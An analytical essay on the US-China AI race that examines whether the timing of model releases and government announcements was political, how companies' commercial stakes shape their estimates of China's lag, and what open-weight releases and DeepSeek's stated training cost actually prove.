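FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, said the timing of DeepSeek's R1 release "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American leadership and in export controls. The researchers Heim and Huang were more certain and compared the timing to that of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. They also noted that results for a preview of R1 had been public since November. If the news was already two months old, DeepSeek had some freedom to choose when to publicize it. Hilotin, in *DeepSeek AI is a 'gift to the world'*, stated as fact that China had waited for the inauguration, but gave no source.

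FDD, Heim and Huang all favoured keeping or tightening the controls. That gave them a reason to treat R1's arrival partly as a publicity stunt, although Heim and Huang stressed that the technology was real.

Although DeepSeek had already previewed R1, it built the finished model on V3, which it released on 26 December, so R1 had probably not been ready for long. Lunar New Year fell on 29 January, and a Chinese company that did not release before the holiday would have had to wait until people returned to work in February. DeepSeek also faced competition. OpenAI had released the full version of its o1 reasoning model only the month before, and Geopolitechs expected the first Chinese team to match it to gain a significant lead at home. Moonshot released its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* referred to the "coordination"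 of the Chinese releases, but two competitors hurrying to release before the holiday would have produced much the same timing.

Inauguration day was also a poor day to seek attention in America. In *AI's Emerging Paradox*, Rinehart (2025) noted that the presidential transition dominated the headlines that week. Verdict described the release as quiet at first and said the news took a few days to sink in. Nvidia's shares did not crash until 27 January.

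A rough calculation shows how far the date alone should move a reader's opinion. Suppose DeepSeek was going to release R1 on one of the 15 weekdays from 6 to 24 January, and that before seeing the date a reader put the chance of deliberate political timing at 10 percent. Suppose also that a deliberately timed release would certainly match. FDD counted Trump's "first week in office" as the match, which covers five of the 15 days, so an innocent release had a one in three chance of matching. The reader's estimate should rise to

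0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 25 percent.

If an observer would have counted only a release on inauguration day itself, the chance of a coincidental match falls to one in 15, and the estimated probability that the release was timed rises from 25 to 63 percent. The initial 10 percent is invented, but the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from whether the observer would also have counted a release on the Tuesday or the Thursday.

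According to Geopolitechs, Liang Wenfeng had DeepSeek release R1 and immediately left for a meeting with Premier Li Qiang at Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing. Senior officials therefore knew of DeepSeek before R1 made it famous, but the meeting does not show that they asked for the release or knew it was coming. The meeting was part of the yearly consultation on the government's work report, and ChinaTalk listed an Olympic gymnast and a specialist in ancient books among the other guests. Baidu's chief executive had attended a similar session the previous January.

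But the meeting does offer another political explanation. Liang may have wanted a fresh success to present to Li. If so, the release coincided with Trump's inauguration only because the meeting and the inauguration both fell on 20 January. Political timing of some kind is plausible, but no public evidence settles the matter, and the case for a signal to Trump is weaker than its popularity suggests.

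### DeepSeek V4 and its many possible dates

V4 shows how easily observers can match a release to a political event. The model was rumoured to be coming out at Lunar New Year but did not. The Financial Times then reported that it would come before the Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals*. On 2 March TechNode (2026) passed on a forecast of a release that week. If V4 had appeared just before the meetings, observers would already have had a political explanation for its timing.

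DeepSeek V4 appeared on 24 April instead, and The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek unveils long-awaited low-cost AI model amid US-China tech tensions* noted that a Trump–Xi summit was due the following month. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) called the date "deliberate" because it came about a year after R1, though the actual gap was 15 months.

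DeepSeek had chosen late April at least two weeks before the release, since CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) reported the plan on 10 April. Rivalry may explain the exact day, because DeepSeek announced V4 within hours of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Liu, 2026, *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release*). Fundraising may also have influenced the timing. Fortune (2026) cited reports that DeepSeek was seeking money from Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation of $20 billion, and a new flagship model would help with that.

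An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster attributed the long wait for V4 to the work of adapting it to Huawei's chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*. That account has a reason to present a delay as progress towards self-reliance, but an analyst quoted before the release in The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions* had said that such a switch would need "substantial re-engineering", and DeepSeek had reportedly struggled with Huawei chips in 2025. Nothing public suggests that DeepSeek had finished V4 and was holding it for the summit.

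### Trade shows, holidays and share sales

Huawei disclosed its three-year plans for AI chips one day before Trump and Xi were due to speak by phone, as The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) noted. InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* predicted that people would see the announcement as "carefully timed". But Huawei made the announcement at its annual conference in Shanghai, and companies usually book such events long before governments arrange a phone call.

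Huawei's disclosure there could still have been strategic, because the company could have left out its chip plans. In the same week, Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of breaking competition law and reportedly ordered large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Revealing a roadmap then would have supported the government's campaign. The roadmap was also an obvious sales pitch to customers who had just lost their usual supplier.

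Moonshot almost certainly chose Kimi K3's launch date on purpose. It launched the model on 16 July 2026, and the next day K3 had its own stand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where AP (2026) photographed it. Companies have to plan stands in advance, and a trade show full of customers and journalists is reason enough to launch then, even though the model's parameters were not due until 27 July. Axios also reported that DeepSeek was expected to update its own model soon, which gave Moonshot a reason to launch first. However, Axios said that Xi was expected to set out Beijing's AI priorities at the conference, so the date doesn't show whether Moonshot had the trade show or the political occasion in mind.

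Phone makers time their releases to the shopping calendar. TechNode noted that by mid-September 2023 Huawei, Oppo and Xiaomi had all updated their flagship phones ahead of the 11 November sales festival. When Huawei released the Mate 70 in November 2024, DigiTimes wrote that the timing seemed to highlight the company's resilience, because new American chip curbs were reportedly due that week. But a phone released every autumn or so will often come out close to a new restriction, since the United States has issued several in the autumn.

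Releases also cluster around share sales. MiniMax and Z.ai, which trades as Knowledge Atlas, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late April their shares were 370 and 700 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Z.ai later announced plans to list in Shanghai as well, according to CAISI's (2026) report on GLM-5.2. A company about to sell shares benefits from releasing a strong new model first, and investors are likely to care more about the release than diplomats do.

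### American announcements

OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish such models. OpenAI had announced the project in March and postponed the release twice by mid-July, so the plan cannot have prompted the project. The release suited the administration, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI chose the date to please it.

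Government announcements differ because the officials who approve them know when the next summit is and can usually wait. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* pointed out that the White House published its memo accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation three weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. But the date has other possible explanations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) noted that a House committee had advanced a bill on the same subject the day before the memo. V4 came out the day after it, and the press had been predicting a late-April release for two weeks.

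The second accusation came on 8 September, 16 days before Xi's visit to Washington, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* said that the coming talks "probably" explained the timing. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reported that the advisory contained more detail than the earlier accusations. The added detail would also fit an investigation that took until September to finish.

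Two of three accusations came in the three weeks before a Trump–Xi summit, which suggests deliberate timing but could be chance. The exception was Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot after Kimi K3's release in July, when no summit was near. The three-week windows before 2026's three Trump–Xi meetings cover 63 days, or 17 percent of the year, so the chance that at least two of three randomly dated accusations would fall in them is about 8 percent. If the July accusation is left out, the chance that both of the others would fall there is only 3 percent. Both figures depend on the three-week window, which was chosen to fit the April memo.

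It is still reasonable to guess that the government published the advisory to apply pressure before the talks. Deliberate timing is more likely here than in most of the company cases, because a government that wanted a calm summit could have held the advisory back for three weeks. But accusations may also come out before a summit without any such plan, because officials collect their complaints about the other side as they prepare, and some are then ready to publish.

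The timing of CAISI's evaluations mostly depends on when models are released, as it did with DeepSeek's V4. CAISI published its V4 results on 1 May, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. That was 13 days before the Beijing summit, but only a week after V4 came out. UK AISI and CAISI also took a week to publish on Kimi K3.

CAISI took longer to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The assessment appeared on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The delay is more likely to have come from a pause on CAISI's public reports than from an attempt to reply to Moonshot. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports while they carried out Trump's executive order on AI, as the Wall Street Journal reported and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized. Senator Budd's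 office (2026) published a letter on 30 June urging the White House to let CAISI publish its research, and Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify the block.

If the reports are right, the pause is the clearest example of a government deciding when capability results can be published. The Journal's sources described a struggle inside the administration over who should review AI models, and there is no sign that the officials who ordered the pause were thinking about Beijing.

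## What companies gain from a wide or a narrow gap

Chip sales, copyright rules and customers' orders can depend on how far China appears to trail the US in AI. Many executives who publicly estimate that gap also lobby on policies that their estimates would affect.

### Nvidia and the Chinese chip market

Nvidia (2025) reported sales of $4.6 billion from the H20, its weakened chip for China, in the quarter ending 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. After the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 that month, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Sternlicht (2025) put the lost revenue at $10.5 billion.

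Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already warned that China was not far behind in AI. In May 2025 he reportedly called the chip controls a "failure". CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs* quoted him telling investors a week later that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally", and that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed to us".

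Huang argues that Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's and write their software for them, and that Huawei will use the income and experience to compete abroad. This is plausible only if Huawei's chips are good enough to use. If they were useless, a ban would deprive Chinese developers of chips without creating a new rival for Nvidia. Huang therefore had a reason to describe his competitors as strong. In a 2026 interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he called them "giants" and recalled that Nvidia had held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls.

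Market share is a poor guide to Huawei's strength. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan reports that Chinese-made chips took nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that about half of them were Huawei's. But Washington had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and Beijing was discouraging purchases of the rest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that favours tighter controls, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company can win a large share of a market that its main rival cannot enter and still supply too few chips.

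By August 2026 the H200, a stronger chip that Trump had cleared for China, made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted purchases. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, and while he was away Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" some chips, including the H200, to China.

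Huang repeated this view on 1 December, when he testified under oath that selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Mast and Moolenaar, who chose that excerpt, want Congress to pass new export controls. The text Huang gave senators two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more cautious. It said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and did not estimate how close China was.

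### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, by contrast, used a narrow gap to argue for fewer legal limits on AI developers. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan, the company wrote that the US lead was not wide and was narrowing, and pointed to DeepSeek. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for copyright rules that would let developers keep training on copyrighted work. Authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over that practice, so the copyright rules could have saved it a lot of money.

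To justify looser copyright rules, OpenAI needed to show that the American lead was short, that paying for copyrighted material or losing access to it would slow American developers appreciably, and that Chinese developers would use the material anyway.

Anthropic wanted a longer lead and stricter controls. In its May 2026 paper, it said that US models were "at least several months ahead" and that Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting quickly. It asked the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and make clear in law that distillation attacks, by which it meant large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, are illegal.

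On 15 July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American AI lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At the midpoints of those ranges, he was attributing about seven and a half months of Chinese progress to this copying, or half the lead he thought the United States could have had.

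Anthropic has a commercial stake in how wide the gap appears. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but pricier ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules that cut Chinese developers off from chips and Claude's answers would weaken those competitors. But telling the public that cheaper models are only months behind gives customers less reason to pay for Anthropic's. Attributing Chinese progress to distillation eases that conflict, because Anthropic can then present Chinese models as both a close threat and copies of its own work.

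The company also gives non-commercial reasons. It argues that a close race would push developers in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression. People can exaggerate for a cause they believe in as easily as for money, so these concerns, even if sincere, would not make the estimate more accurate.

### Open models and investors

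Supporters of American open-weight models cite the popularity of Chinese ones. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had passed US models in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. He suggested that the US government offer American laboratories incentives to release more open models. Mozilla, the source of the four-month estimate for Chinese open-weight models, has long campaigned for open-source software, and a short lag helps its case that open models are good enough to use.

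Nvidia profits from open models wherever they come from, because people need chips to run them. It warned investors in August that limits on its support for applications built on DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi could materially harm its business. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) noted. If the purchase goes through, a company that lobbies for open models will own the site whose download counts are used as evidence of their success. Nvidia would then decide how much of the underlying data outsiders could check, though nothing suggests that it would alter the counts.

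Why the gap is narrow matters to investors as much as how narrow it is. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Nvidia's shareholders because it seemed to show that a developer could get close to the frontier with few chips. If China had narrowed the gap by buying more chips, that would have been good news for them.

Access to the Chinese market would now be a bonus for Nvidia. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026 without assuming any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. If it won half of the $50 billion-a-year market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described, its revenue would rise by about $6 billion a quarter, or 5 percent.

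### Chinese companies between two governments

Chinese developers have the usual reasons to look close to the frontier. Z.ai, for example, compared GLM-5.2 with recent Claude models while it had shareholders to satisfy and was planning a second listing. The press can also have a stake. Chow reported in the South China Morning Post in July 2026 that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

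DeepSeek was reportedly looking for investors when it admitted that V4 trailed the frontier. The admission deserves some weight because it didn't help the company's sales or fundraising, although the lag DeepSeek gave was still shorter than CAISI's estimate. Admitting a small weakness can make a company's other claims more believable, so an admission may understate the problem.

Chinese companies that talk about chip shortages have to consider how two governments will respond. Washington restricts what Nvidia can sell them, and Beijing restricts what they can buy. If they tell Beijing that the shortage hurts them, they may get state help or permission to import chips. But the same statement also gives Washington evidence that its controls are working, and therefore a reason to keep them.

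Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying US chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. A company trying to persuade Beijing to allow imports would say this too. Liang Wenfeng's private remark to Premier Li about chips, described earlier, may have had the same motive. But neither speaker had any reason to want Washington to hear that the controls were effective, so their remarks are better evidence of a real shortage than a claim from an American supporter of controls.

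Listed companies have given similar warnings. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported in November that Tencent and Alibaba expected delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans as new US rules limited access to advanced chips and overseas data centres. Such news can hurt a share price, but a chip shortage is also a more comfortable explanation for slow growth than poor management.

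Chinese state media tend to stress the opposite. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quoted experts who said that American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. Anthropic says such claims are probably an attempt to influence US policymakers. But Huang makes much the same argument, and so does Chan, who works at a think tank rather than a chip company.

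### How one gap supports two policies

Huang and Anthropic agree that China is close behind, yet they want opposite policies. The case for loosening the controls runs roughly as follows.

1. Washington imposed the controls to keep Chinese AI well behind.
2. Chinese models are close behind anyway.
3. They would be about as close without the controls.
4. The controls cost American companies sales and help Huawei grow.
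5. Washington should therefore loosen them.

The case for tightening uses the same second premise.

1. A longer American lead would make the United States safer.
2. Chinese models are close behind.
3. They would be closer still without the controls, and they keep up largely through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation.
4. Washington can close those routes at an acceptable cost.
5. Washington should therefore tighten the controls.

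Both arguments depend mostly on the third premise, and measuring the present gap cannot settle it. Suppose the lag is six months. The controls have gained the United States one month if the lag would otherwise have been five months, but six months if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up. An evaluator would report the same lag in either case.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how chip controls could be effective even if the gap is small. By RAND's figures, the United States has roughly six to ten times China's computing capacity, but a country with few chips can still concentrate them on training one strong model. The shortage instead limits how many laboratories it can support, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. If this explanation is right, model benchmarks are a poor measure of the effect of chip controls.

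Other evidence supports parts of each case. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, which contradicts the third premise of the case for loosening. He also thinks they pushed Beijing into a huge effort to make its own chips, which may leave China stronger later. He gives distillation less weight than Anthropic does, arguing that it improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all.

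If Chan is right about both the short-term gain and the long-term cost, the choice depends on when the lead matters most. Anthropic expects AI to transform the economy and military power by 2028, so it values even a temporary lead very highly. Huang emphasizes whose chips the world will build on, a question that could take much longer to settle. Someone who expects slow progress in AI has more reason to worry about a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. People who argue about how many months China trails may therefore be disagreeing about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

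A wide gap would not end the argument either.

| | Argument for loosening controls | Argument for tightening or keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | The controls failed, so stop losing sales | Loopholes remain, so close them |
| Wide gap | The lead is safe, so selling older chips costs little | The controls work, so build on them |

Lutnick used the wide-gap argument for loosening when he defended sales of the H20. Anthropic's paper uses both arguments in the right-hand column, calling the controls "incredibly successful" and Chinese laboratories "not far behind". Both claims can be true if loopholes explain why the laboratories are close despite the controls, but together they leave neither a short lag nor a long one as evidence against the policy.

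Anthropic says that closing the loopholes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Washington strictly enforces the rules announced in autumn 2026 and Chinese models are still six months behind in 2028, the case for tightening will look much weaker. If the lag grows to 18 months, Huang's claim that the controls failed will be hard to defend, although he could still be right that they strengthened Huawei. These outcomes would be an imperfect test, because changes in how long American companies withhold finished models would also change the public lag.

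### Testing the charge of self-interest

Critics on each side say the other side's estimates serve its profits. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), accused Anthropic of begging for government intervention to further "its own selfish interests". ABC News pointed out that Huang and Nvidia have a financial incentive to seek access to China. Both companies have financial incentives, but that does not show whether the incentives changed what they said.

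One way to test whether executives believe a claim is to see whether they change it when their financial incentive changes. In May 2025, the $50 billion Chinese market was worth 28 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at that quarter's rate of sales. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, when Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, the same $50 billion was worth 11 percent. Huang's case for selling to China hardly changed, even though making it had become politically dangerous. This is only mild evidence that he believes it, because $50 billion is still a lot of money and Nvidia also wants to stop Huawei from becoming a competitor elsewhere.

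Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 while Huang was away suggests the opposite, since the company changed course when its leadership and political position changed. But it gave up very little revenue, and the decision was about what to sell rather than how strong China was.

Securities filings offer a partial check on lobbying claims, because companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Nvidia's August filing said that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers to challenge it worldwide. That matches what Huang tells politicians, even though it is unwelcome news for shareholders. But companies have a legal incentive to list every possible danger in the risk section of a filing, so the statement is better evidence that Nvidia takes the threat seriously than that the threat is large.

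Anthropic's figure can also be compared with estimates from others who had less at stake. Chan said only that China lagged by "several months or more". CAISI's 2026 estimates of eight and six months fall within Chhabra's range, and UK AISI's estimate for hacking was slightly shorter. Kimi K3 came out the day after Chhabra spoke, and most estimates that followed were shorter than his.

A company that wanted to frighten officials into action might give a shorter lag than everyone else. Anthropic did not, perhaps because it was being honest or because pride in its own models led it to give a longer one. It may also have chosen the figure for its effect on officials. A lag of six to nine months is short enough to alarm them and long enough to make the lead seem worth defending. A few weeks might persuade them that the race was already lost, and three years would persuade them that nothing was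 urgent.

Chhabra's claim about distillation warrants more skepticism because Anthropic holds most of the account data, outsiders cannot observe how good Chinese models would have been without copying, and Anthropic is asking for a law on this subject.

Chan's account partly supports Huang's claims about Huawei. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best, which counts against any suggestion that Huawei has caught up. But he also reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and was linking chips into large systems to make up for their weakness. He agrees with Huang that the controls spurred this effort.

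A forecaster with little at stake can still be unreliable. RAND's commentary, which supported export controls, predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. The prediction was awkward for the policy the commentary favoured, which is a good sign of honesty. But it was wrong by CAISI's measure, which still showed China several months behind a year later.

### How far to discount an interested claim

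A motive makes a statement less informative. How informative it remains depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks a narrow gap and a wide one are equally likely, and then hears someone call the gap narrow. The percentages for each speaker are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "narrow" if the gap is narrow | Chance of saying it if the gap is wide | Reader's new estimate that it is narrow |
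|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Company that gains from a narrow gap | 95% | 76% | 56% |
| Lobbyist who always says "narrow" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

For the company, the calculation is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) = 0.56, so its statement barely changes the reader's estimate. The lobbyist's statement does not change it at all. A motive to say "narrow" can at most make a statement worthless as evidence. It cannot turn the statement into evidence that the gap is wide, so a reader is mistaken to conclude that China must be far behind because Huang profits from saying otherwise.

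If the same company called the gap wide, its statement would be much stronger evidence. It would say this 5 percent of the time if the gap were narrow and 24 percent of the time if it were wide, so the reader's estimate of the probability that the gap is narrow should fall from 50 percent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.24), or 17 percent. The same statement from the analyst would have lowered it only to 20 percent. DeepSeek's admission of a lag is therefore stronger evidence than Moonshot's list of favourable benchmarks.

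A company's motives are a reason to discount its claims only when the reader has to take those claims on trust. The reader doesn't need to consider Z.ai's motives when judging a score that CAISI has reproduced, or Anthropic's when judging a published comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans that anyone can check. A company may still have chosen which true facts to mention, so the reader should also look for the ones it left out.

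Nvidia and Anthropic are opponents on export controls, but both say that Chinese AI is close behind. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because each can use a narrow gap to argue for its own policy. They disagree about Huawei, whose strength helps Nvidia's argument and hurts Anthropic's. If Anthropic began to call Huawei a serious rival, or Nvidia began to call it weak, that would be more informative than another statement from either company that China is catching up.

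## Open-weight releases as evidence of capability

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, also called weights, anyone with enough computing power can test its claims about the model's performance. Observers might also take the release as a sign of confidence, since a weak company could hardly afford to give away its best product, but this is much weaker evidence than the ability to test the model.

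### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, but productive people find it easier, so an amount y of education costs a productive person y/2 and an unproductive person y.

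Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1. The education costs an unproductive applicant y*, so they will skip it if y* is above 1. It costs a productive applicant y*/2, so they will get it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers can use education to identify productive applicants even if those applicants learned nothing useful from it. This works only because education costs productive applicants less. If it cost both groups the same, either both would get it or neither would.

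James Fearon, whose earlier work explained why rivals distrust each other's announcements, applied the idea to foreign policy in 1997. A government can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example to move troops to a border. It can also tie its hands with a public commitment, which does it little harm unless it breaks the commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war.

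*Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied these ideas to AI. It added instalment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but may later recover. Its subject was how governments and companies can show good intentions, not ability. In one of its cases, Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a similar product, giving up a possible head start to show restraint.

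Open-weight releases have some features of all four kinds of costly signal. Moonshot tied its hands when it promised to publish Kimi K3's parameters by 27 July 2026, because missing the date would have been embarrassing. Publishing them was a sunk cost, because a developer cannot recall a file that others have copied. A laboratory that publishes every new generation incurs the cost in instalments, and one that wins customers through its free models recovers some of the money.

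### What Chinese developers give up and get back

Open-weight releases fail Spence's condition that a signal must cost strong senders less than weak ones, because a strong laboratory gives up more money by publishing its model. If an excellent model would have earned $500 million and a mediocre one $20 million, the weak laboratory gives up one twenty-fifth as much. If observers rewarded publication alone, weak laboratories would have the most reason to publish. In practice they gain little, because people can run the model and see that it is mediocre. The evidence of ability comes from running the model, and that evidence would be just as good if publishing had cost nothing.

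The expense of releasing a model might still be evidence of something outsiders cannot check, such as a better model in development. A laboratory that is about to replace a model loses little by giving it away. But so does a laboratory with few paying customers, and an outsider may not know which kind released the model.

Chinese developers also benefit considerably from releasing their models. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, they originally did so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggested that publishing could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers, which were already so overloaded that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. If customers want 150 units of service and a company's chips can supply 100, other hosts can supply the remaining 50 without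 taking sales from the company.

Moonshot also kept some commercial control over Kimi K3. The licence, which Willison (2026) quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A year earlier, the K2 licence asked large users only to display the model's name. DeepSeek gave up more with R1, which it published under a standard licence that lets anyone sell access.

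*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3 was not cheap. According to Artificial Analysis, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. Seven companies offered K3 on the day its weights became available to download, most of them at Moonshot's price. Competition among hosts usually gives outsiders a rough idea of what a model costs to run, but K3's licence may have kept prices up.

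The loss of secrecy was greater. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* carried Moonshot's announcement that it was also publishing a technical report and some of its training software, which competitors in both countries can use. But rivals already knew about one of K3's main design features from an earlier Moonshot paper. For K3, at least, the net loss from publishing was probably modest, and a government would be unwise to infer much from Moonshot's willingness to accept it.

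### What a download proves

A tester who has a model's weights can run it on private machines, using tests the developer did not choose. Testing through the developer's own service means sending the developer the questions, so a held-out test may not stay held out for long. Downloaded weights also do not change, so the model cannot have trained on a test written after its release.

A test of a model's released weights measures its performance at a given computing budget. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used, for example, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average within that limit, and might have done better with a larger one. Better tools or extra training could also raise a model's score, so the test result is a minimum for what users of the weights can achieve.

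The file also reveals the model's structure. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on K3's published configuration, that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The number of parameters used per token largely determines how much computation an answer needs.

Although K3's weights are public, most people have to use a copy hosted by someone else, because just holding its 1.56 terabytes of parameters in memory requires about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A host that compresses the model or sets it up badly may get worse results. Moonshot publishes a tool for checking other companies' versions of its models.

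| Claim about a model | What the parameters show | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| It performs well | Performance on any test the tester likes | Enough chips |
| It is cheap to run | Computation per token | Prices for chips and power |
| It was cheap to train | One factor in the calculation | Amount of training data, failed runs, accounts |
| Its developer used only permitted chips | Nothing reliable | Purchase and data-centre records |
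| Its developer did not copy a rival | Hints at most | Training data, the rival's account logs |
| It is the developer's best | Nothing | Access to the laboratory |

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the parameters of its V3 model in December 2024, with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576 million. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek based this figure on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use, at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 57 days to complete those hours.

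Outsiders can partly check this. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek said that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, training took

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The estimated computation for DeepSeek-V3's training run, spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, or a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs commonly achieve about this rate, so the cost is believable for a single run. But of the figures used in this estimate, only the 37 billion active parameters comes from the published file. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens, the run would have cost about twice as much, and no one could tell from the file.

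Most of the dispute was about what the $5.6 million covered. DeepSeek's report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the total could be "much higher". Unnamed experts told Reuters that the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion, and another source told Wired that DeepSeek had probably used around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Mok estimated that the 10,000 older A100 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned would alone have cost close to $80 million, 14 times the published figure.

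These numbers do not contradict each other. Rent for one successful training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends, and a company that buys chips can use them for much else. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an American company's data-centre budget was a mistake, but DeepSeek had itself stated what the figure excluded. Mok found no substantive evidence against the figure, though he thought DeepSeek had chosen an accounting method that made it look as economical as possible. As with V4's scores, that choice could be strategic disclosure or ordinary advertising.

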